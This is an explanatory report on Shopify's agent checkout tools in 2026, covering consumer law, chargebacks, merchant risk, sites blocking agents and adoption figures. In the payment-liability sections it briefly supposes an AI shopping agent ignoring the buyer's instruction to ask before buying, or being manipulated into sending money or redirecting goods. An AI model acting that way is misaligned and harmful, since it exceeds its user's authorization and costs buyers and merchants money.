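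Under an exception in the 1999 law, people can undo an error they made while dealing with a company's automated system if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. The exception fits someone who typed 11 instead of 1, but it is unclear whether it also covers an error by the buyer's own software. A Shopify merchant could also reply that the checkout displayed the order before the agent placed it. No court appears to have resolved this for a shopping agent.

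Merchants are in a weaker position in the EU. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a trader must ensure that consumers, when ordering, explicitly acknowledge that they will have to pay. If the order involves pressing a button, the button must carry words such as "order with obligation to pay". Otherwise, the consumer isn't bound. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a hotel booking case that only the words on the button count, not the surrounding page.

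An agent that calls `complete_checkout` doesn't press this button, and the buyer may never see it. The merchant could argue that the buyer acknowledged the duty to pay by answering "yes" in the agent's chat, or authorized the agent to acknowledge it for them. The buyer could reply that the directive makes the trader responsible for obtaining the acknowledgement, and that a chat run by another company doesn't meet that responsibility. This argument seems stronger if the chat never mentioned payment. The Court of Justice doesn't appear to have considered such a case, so merchants in the EU are taking a legal risk on a feature that Shopify turned on for them.

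### Whether the bank has to refund the payment

Buyers may also ask their bank to reverse the charge. US federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, and card networks often waive even that. But the use counts as unauthorized only if a person other than the cardholder used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it.

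In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and, by his account, allowed him to spend up to $500. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the law's $50 liability limit didn't apply, because the cardholder had voluntarily let the associate use the card. A bank could make the same argument if a buyer connected an agent to Shop Pay and the agent ignored an instruction to ask before buying.

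The comparison isn't exact, because software isn't a person. A court might treat the order as the buyer's own act, which would rule out a claim of unauthorized use, or attribute it to the company that runs the agent. If an attacker had redirected the goods to the attacker's address, the buyer would have a much better claim, because someone else caused the purchase and the buyer got nothing from it.

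A different federal law covers debit cards. It limits the buyer's liability for unauthorized payments to $50 if the buyer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss or theft. Delay can raise the limit to $500 or more. The law generally doesn't protect buyers from payments made by someone they gave the card or another means of access, unless they have told the bank that this person no longer has permission. Courts don't appear to have decided whether logging an agent in to a payment service counts as giving it such access.

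Credit card holders can also dispute a charge if a shop didn't deliver the goods as agreed. This is unlikely to help a buyer if the agent ordered the wrong jumper and the shop sent it.

### What the merchant and the agent's maker risk

When a buyer disputes a charge, the bank can start a chargeback, which takes the money from the merchant under the card network's rules. For online orders, the merchant usually bears the loss if the dispute is about fraud, but if the buyer passed a 3D Secure check, the loss generally moves to the bank that issued the card. So a purchase that an agent makes without this check may be convenient for the buyer but riskier for the merchant.

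The merchant can show the bank what the agent ordered and where the parcel went, but not that the buyer said "yes", because that conversation is in the agent maker's records. Shopify's browser tools don't provide a record of what the buyer authorized. The agent programmes from Visa and Mastercard could help if they give banks and merchants one.

As the merchant of record, the shop has to handle these disputes itself. Shopify Protect has offered some US merchants cover against fraud chargebacks on eligible Shop Pay orders. It doesn't cover other disputes, so the merchant's loss could depend on whether the bank classifies an order the buyer never approved as fraud or as a complaint about the purchase.

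Agent makers are better placed than merchants to prevent such orders, because they control how the agent asks for approval, but their terms can limit how much they owe when one goes through. For example, OpenAI's US terms from December 2024 cap its liability at $100 or what the customer paid for the service over the previous year, whichever is greater. Consumer law may override such a cap in some places. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software. They compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for money spent on an unwanted purchase.

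Few buyers or merchants would go to court over a $130 order. Accepting the return is often cheaper for the merchant than fighting a chargeback, even if the agent caused the mistake. The merchant then pays for shipping and handling, and the company that made the agent may never hear about the order.

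## October to December 2026: who uses and who refuses agent checkout

How often merchants handle such returns depends on how many buyers let an agent place orders. By October 2026, the checkout tools were running on every eligible Shopify checkout, but many buyers had no agent that could use the tools.

### Browsers and agents that support the tools

Shopify says that it supports agents only in browsers built on Chromium, such as Chrome and Edge. McSaveney cites September figures for New Zealand from StatCounter, a web analytics company. Chrome had 56.8% of browsing, Edge 9.3%, Samsung Internet 3.2% and Opera 1.2%, for a total of 70.5%. Safari had 24.3% and Firefox 3.6%. The share of browsing where agent checkout is supported is probably below 70.5%, because Chrome on an iPhone normally runs on Apple's WebKit engine.

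The agent's maker also has to connect it to WebMCP. Google said in May that Gemini in Chrome would soon support the standard. But according to McSaveney, by mid-October Google had announced auto browse, which lets Gemini operate websites, only for paying subscribers in the United States and India. He concluded that such agents hadn't yet reached New Zealand buyers in large numbers, and that local merchants therefore had a few months to prepare. The browser in ChatGPT's desktop app is another possible way to reach the tools.

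People who use Meta's Muse don't need a particular browser because Muse has its own in Meta's cloud. Meta launched Muse in the United States, and by November it said people in Singapore could also use it to research products and compare prices, according to EconoTimes' *AI Shopping Tools Move Toward Checkout as Retailers Guard Data and Ads* (2026).

Shopify's own test showed that an agent can complete a checkout with the tools, but Shopify didn't name the agent. Forter, a company that screens online purchases for fraud, found that Muse placed 53% of the orders made by AI agents, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). This doesn't establish that Muse uses Checkout WebMCP, because Muse could have placed those orders through Shopify's servers, by clicking through pages, or with other retailers such as Walmart.

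McSaveney suggests that merchants have a developer turn on the WebMCP testing flag in Chrome to see which tools their store registers. This won't show how Gemini or Muse would handle the store's age check or delivery calendar.

### Buying through Shop MCP

In October, agents that couldn't use the browser tools got another way to buy, through Shop MCP, the server Shopify runs for shopping agents. Shopify's *Shop MCP* describes the August version, which could only search for products. An agent could ask for "a gift for a coffee lover" and get back pictures, prices, ratings and links. The buyer then followed a link to make the purchase. The newer version can also build carts and complete checkouts.

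Shopify has turned more than a billion product pages into data that agents can read, according to *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026).

Suppose a buyer asks an assistant for waterproof hiking boots under $150 and has no shop in mind. The assistant searches the catalogue through Shop MCP and shows a few pairs from different merchants. If the buyer has signed in with Shop, the search can also use their saved preferences. The buyer picks a pair, and the assistant builds a cart and creates a checkout. The assistant shows the total and places the order once the buyer confirms it and chooses a payment method. If the buyer adds socks from a second merchant, the assistant creates a second checkout.

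A browser agent would normally start at a store the buyer had already opened, and the buyer could watch the cart fill. With Shop MCP, the buyer may never see the boot shop's site. But Shop MCP doesn't need an experimental browser feature, so an assistant can offer it to someone who uses Safari or has no web page open.

Shop MCP is also easier for developers, who don't need an API key (a code that identifies their software to a server) or their own UCP profile. Developers who use UCP directly have to manage buyers' identities and consent, and still need Shopify's permission to complete purchases. Shop MCP handles all of this, so it may suit some developers who had been waiting for that permission. However, their buyers would have to sign in with Shop or finish on the merchant's page. Shopify suggests using UCP directly for companies that want to identify buyers only through their own accounts.

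Shopify also decides the order in which Shop MCP returns products, unless the developer re-sorts them. Experiments on shopping agents have shown that a product's position can strongly affect what a model buys. Developers who want to replace Shopify's ranking entirely can use its separate catalogue servers.

Harley Finkelstein, Shopify's president, argues that agents "reward specificity" and so help smaller sellers. In the third quarter, 74% of purchases that Shopify attributed to AI came from outside its 100 largest product categories. This fits his argument, but Ehsan doesn't give the share for ordinary purchases, and if it were 70%, agents would have changed little.

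### What merchants can turn off

Shopify turned on the browser tools for its merchants, and its documentation describes no way for ordinary stores to turn them off. Hydrogen, Shopify's framework for separately built storefronts, also loads the tools by default from its October 2026 version when the browser supports WebMCP, but developers can disable them by setting `webMcp` to `false`.

This setting covers only the storefront, since the checkout registers its own tools. An agent could still click through a Hydrogen store's product pages to the checkout and apparently find the tools there. The setting therefore suits a merchant who doesn't want agents rearranging the cart, but not one who wants people to place every order.

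McSaveney complains that, with Amazon and Shopify on opposite sides, every store owner is on one side "whether they chose it or not". Shopify's best reply is that agents were already buying from its stores by clicking, so turning off the tools wouldn't keep them out. But that doesn't explain why merchants can't turn them off. Shopify can evidently withhold the tools where it wants to, since it already leaves them off wholesale checkouts and several other kinds. Merchants also bear most of the cost of returns and disputes, which is a good reason to let them decide.

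Merchants have some influence over what agents tell buyers. When an agent asks about returns or opening hours, Shopify's current tool, `ask_business`, passes the question to the store's question-answering service if the store has one. Otherwise, the tool answers from the store's published policies and FAQ pages. A merchant can therefore improve the answers by writing a clear cancellation policy.

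### Lost extras and lost credit

A merchant can also miss out on sales when an agent completes an order correctly. Many shops earn part of their income from unplanned purchases, and an agent with a precise instruction may not make any.

*No Shirt, No Shoes, No Service for Bots* (Tunguz, 2026) uses this to explain why United Airlines and Amazon block shopping agents at checkout. Tunguz estimates that advertising and extras such as seat upgrades, trip insurance and extended warranties bring in 12% to 20% of revenue and equal 100% to 127% of operating profit. The second range can exceed 100% if it compares income from extras with profit after all costs. For example, a company with $100 in revenue, $12 of it from extras, and $10 in operating profit would have a ratio of 120%. Losing the extras would cut profit by less than $12, because they cost money to provide, but the company would still have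 a strong reason to keep agents away.

The same concern is smaller for a typical boot shop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it makes $30 on a pair of boots and $6 on a can of waterproofing spray, which one buyer in ten adds. If agents replaced human buyers for 100 orders and never bought the spray, the shop would lose $60, which two extra boot sales would make up. A shop that depends on subscriptions or expensive accessories would need many more extra sales.

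Shopify's design partly addresses this problem, because an agent's changes to the cart can still open the store's drawer of suggested products. At checkout, though, the agent can't use the tools to accept an offer of gift wrapping if the wrapping counts as a product. It would have to return to the storefront or let the buyer accept the offer.

Merchants also need to know which advertisement or website brought in a sale to decide where to spend money. The browser checkout tools ignore attribution data from an agent, so the agent's maker can't use the tools to claim credit for a sale. The buyer's session may still show how they reached the store, as it would for any visitor.

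Shop MCP, by contrast, lets developers earn commission on sales. Together, these two policies give an agent's developer a reason to prefer Shop MCP to the merchant's own site. They also give the developer a financial interest in the sale, which a buyer might want to know before taking the agent's advice.

### Whether merchants keep their customers

Shopify's main argument for the browser route is that the merchant keeps the site, the brand and the customer. This is true in the simplest case, where the buyer watches the agent work in an adjacent panel, sees the merchant's name and photographs, and gets a receipt from the merchant. It is less true when the browser runs in Meta's cloud and the buyer sees only WhatsApp messages.

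Shopify made a similar promise when it announced that merchants could sell through Copilot Checkout, which lets people buy inside Microsoft's assistant. In the announcement, Microsoft's Nayna Sheth said merchants would remain "in control from start to finish" (Shopify's *The agentic commerce platform*). But Microsoft decides much of what shoppers see in Copilot before the checkout opens, so merchants can lose much of their influence over the sale even if they remain the legal seller.

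The better evidence for Shopify is that AI brings stores new customers. Over the Black Friday weekend, new buyers' share of orders that came through AI was about twice their share in other channels, according to Media Innovation's *ShopifyのBFCM世界売上高が前年比24％増の181億ドル AI経由注文は6.6倍に* (2026). A small merchant might accept fewer add-on sales in return for customers it would otherwise have to reach through advertising. One weekend of data can't show whether those customers come back.

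### Companies that keep agents out

Amazon was the most prominent company to block Muse, but others also restricted agents in the following weeks. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes a report from The Verge, gives several examples:

- Delta Air Lines prevented agents from booking tickets for their users.
- Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, admitted only agents that paid for its data licensing program.
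- JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab blocked agents from customers' accounts and cited security.

People also reported that their agents could no longer use Cars.com or Amtrak. On Amazon, they reported problems not only with Muse but also with xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots, and Instinct, the agent that Shopify made a partner in September. Ehsan adds that eBay and Kohl's limit or block what agents can do.

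These companies are protecting different things. Yelp sells its reviews as data, so an agent that reads them for free competes with one of its products. Its terms also allow access to agents whose makers pay.

Banks have the strongest case for refusing agents, because a customer may never recover money that a manipulated agent has sent to a stranger, while shoppers can usually return an unwanted jumper. In late November, American Express warned customers that an agent that signs in with their credentials "may no longer be able to connect", according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). This needn't affect American Express cards saved in Shop Pay, because an agent can pay with a saved card without signing in to the buyer's American Express account.

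Ehsan argues that every site that blocks agents makes Shopify's stores more useful to the companies that build those agents. This makes sense for Amazon, which sells many of the same goods, but less so for Delta or JPMorgan Chase, because Shopify's stores don't sell substitutes for flights or banking.

The closures could even hurt Shopify. People are more likely to set up an agent, connect their accounts and perhaps pay for a subscription if it can handle most of their errands. If agents can shop for boots but can't book a flight or check a bank balance, fewer people may have one to shop with.

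### Walmart's accidental blocks

Walmart's site blocked some orders from Muse, even though Walmart wanted them and Meta had made it a partner, along with Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. On 6 October, TechCrunch reported that agents were getting stuck at the site's button for verifying that visitors are human. McSaveney recounts that a spokesperson told TechCrunch the blocks weren't intentional.

The cause was ordinary security software. Shops receive a lot of harmful automated traffic, including programs that test stolen passwords or buy up scarce goods for resale. To block it, sites look for signs of automation and test suspicious visitors. A customer's agent buying milk shows many of the same signs. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a summary of the TechCrunch report, attributes the problem to systems that can't reliably distinguish customers' agents from harmful programs.

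A partnership between two companies' executives doesn't guarantee that one company's agent can use the other's site. The site's security team also has to be able to recognise the agent and make an exception for it. Signed requests can help only if the site's security software reads the signatures.

A small merchant could have the same trouble without noticing, so McSaveney advises Shopify merchants to check their bot defences. If an extra security service on the storefront stops an agent, the agent never reaches the checkout tools, and the merchant may see only a visitor who left.

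By November, Walmart was preparing Agent Profiles, according to EconoTimes. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes retailers as deciding how, or whether, to let agents in.

### The Personal Agent Protocol

On the day of the TechCrunch report, Sierra, which makes customer service AI, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for how personal agents deal with businesses. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists the protocol's developers as Sierra, Meta, Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart.

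The list includes makers of agents, such as Meta and Instinct, and businesses that want to receive them, such as Walmart. Sierra and Genesys sell customer-service systems, so the protocol probably has uses beyond purchases, such as asking a shop about a late parcel or arranging a return.

Amazon, Google and OpenAI aren't on the list. Dina (2026) points out in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* that Stripe and Shopify had already joined a rival protocol run by Visa. Both also support UCP. A payments company can sensibly join several standards to avoid backing the wrong one, so its name on a list is little evidence of which standard it expects to win.

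As protocols multiply, small developers lack the resources to support them all. In November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival AI companies were working together on protocols so that agents could communicate.

A shared standard could fix Walmart's problem, because Walmart wants to admit agents and needs a reliable way to recognise them. It would help agents much less at Delta or Amazon, which could use the same identification method to block them more accurately.

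### Visits from AI and orders that began with AI

Shopify's sales figures combine orders from people who follow a link from a chatbot such as ChatGPT and check out themselves with orders placed by agents. Merchants need to separate the two. The first kind has been growing for more than a year and doesn't depend on the September tools.

Finkelstein told investors in November that AI traffic in the third quarter was 2.6 times its level a year earlier and that orders had grown "even faster at 3.3x". If both figures cover the same visitors, orders per AI visit rose about 27%. As in Rijo's account of the results, these orders include purchases that people completed themselves.

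On the morning of Black Friday, Finkelstein said that Shop app sales through AI agents had grown about 3.3 times in a year, and that agents were playing a significant part in Black Friday for the first time. Unlike the earlier 3.3 figure, this one covers only the Shop app and comes closer to counting purchases through agents, though it could still include purchases that the buyer completed. Ehsan notes that Shopify gave no dollar figure.

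Over the whole weekend, from 27 to 30 November, merchants sold goods worth $18.1 billion, 24% more than the year before. Media Innovation reports that orders through AI were 6.6 times the previous year's number. *Shopify records 24 percent increase in Black Friday Cyber Monday sales* (Cole, 2026) instead reports a 6.6 percent rise in what it calls agentic shopping. The percentage is almost certainly a mistake, because AI orders would then have grown more slowly than Shopify's total sales, just after a quarter in which AI orders had more than tripled.

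Cole's description of these orders as agentic is also doubtful, because "through AI" could mean that an assistant sent the buyer to the store. The weekend figure therefore doesn't measure how many people used the new checkout tools. Cole also says visits from AI rose 5.8 percent, which is probably another slip for 5.8 times.

Figures from other companies have similar limits. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* that traffic from shopping agents on commercetools, another platform for online stores, quadrupled in a month during the Black Friday period, and that personal agents accounted for most of it. Tunguz reports that agent traffic on the web grew eightfold between August and October. An agent that compares a coffee machine's price at 20 shops makes 20 visits for at most one purchase, so traffic can grow much faster than sales.

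Chrome's available WebMCP figures don't measure purchases either. The 172 million tool registrations that Google's Dominic Farolino cited in August came before the checkout tools existed. A page can also register its tools even when the visitor has no agent.

### How many orders agents place

Shopify hasn't published the number or value of orders that agents place in its stores, or separated those made with the browser tools from those made through its servers. The best evidence comes from broader estimates, which differ enormously.

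*More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose products, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150. Ehsan reports that Bain & Co., a consulting firm, estimates that agents make 0.4% of online purchases worldwide, or one in 250, which is about 25 times the share Manic reports.

On the morning of Black Friday, Shopify's merchants were receiving about 27,000 orders a minute. If one in 6,150 came from an agent, that would be four or five a minute. At Bain's rate, it would be 108. Neither rate is specific to Shopify. Its stores are more open to agents than many others, so the true number could be higher than four or five.

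The two estimates may also define an agent's purchase differently. Bain's would be much larger if it included purchases where an agent chose the product and filled the cart but a person paid. By either estimate, agents' purchases are a very small part of online shopping. Bain puts them at 0.2% of online spending, so the average one is worth about half as much as an ordinary order.
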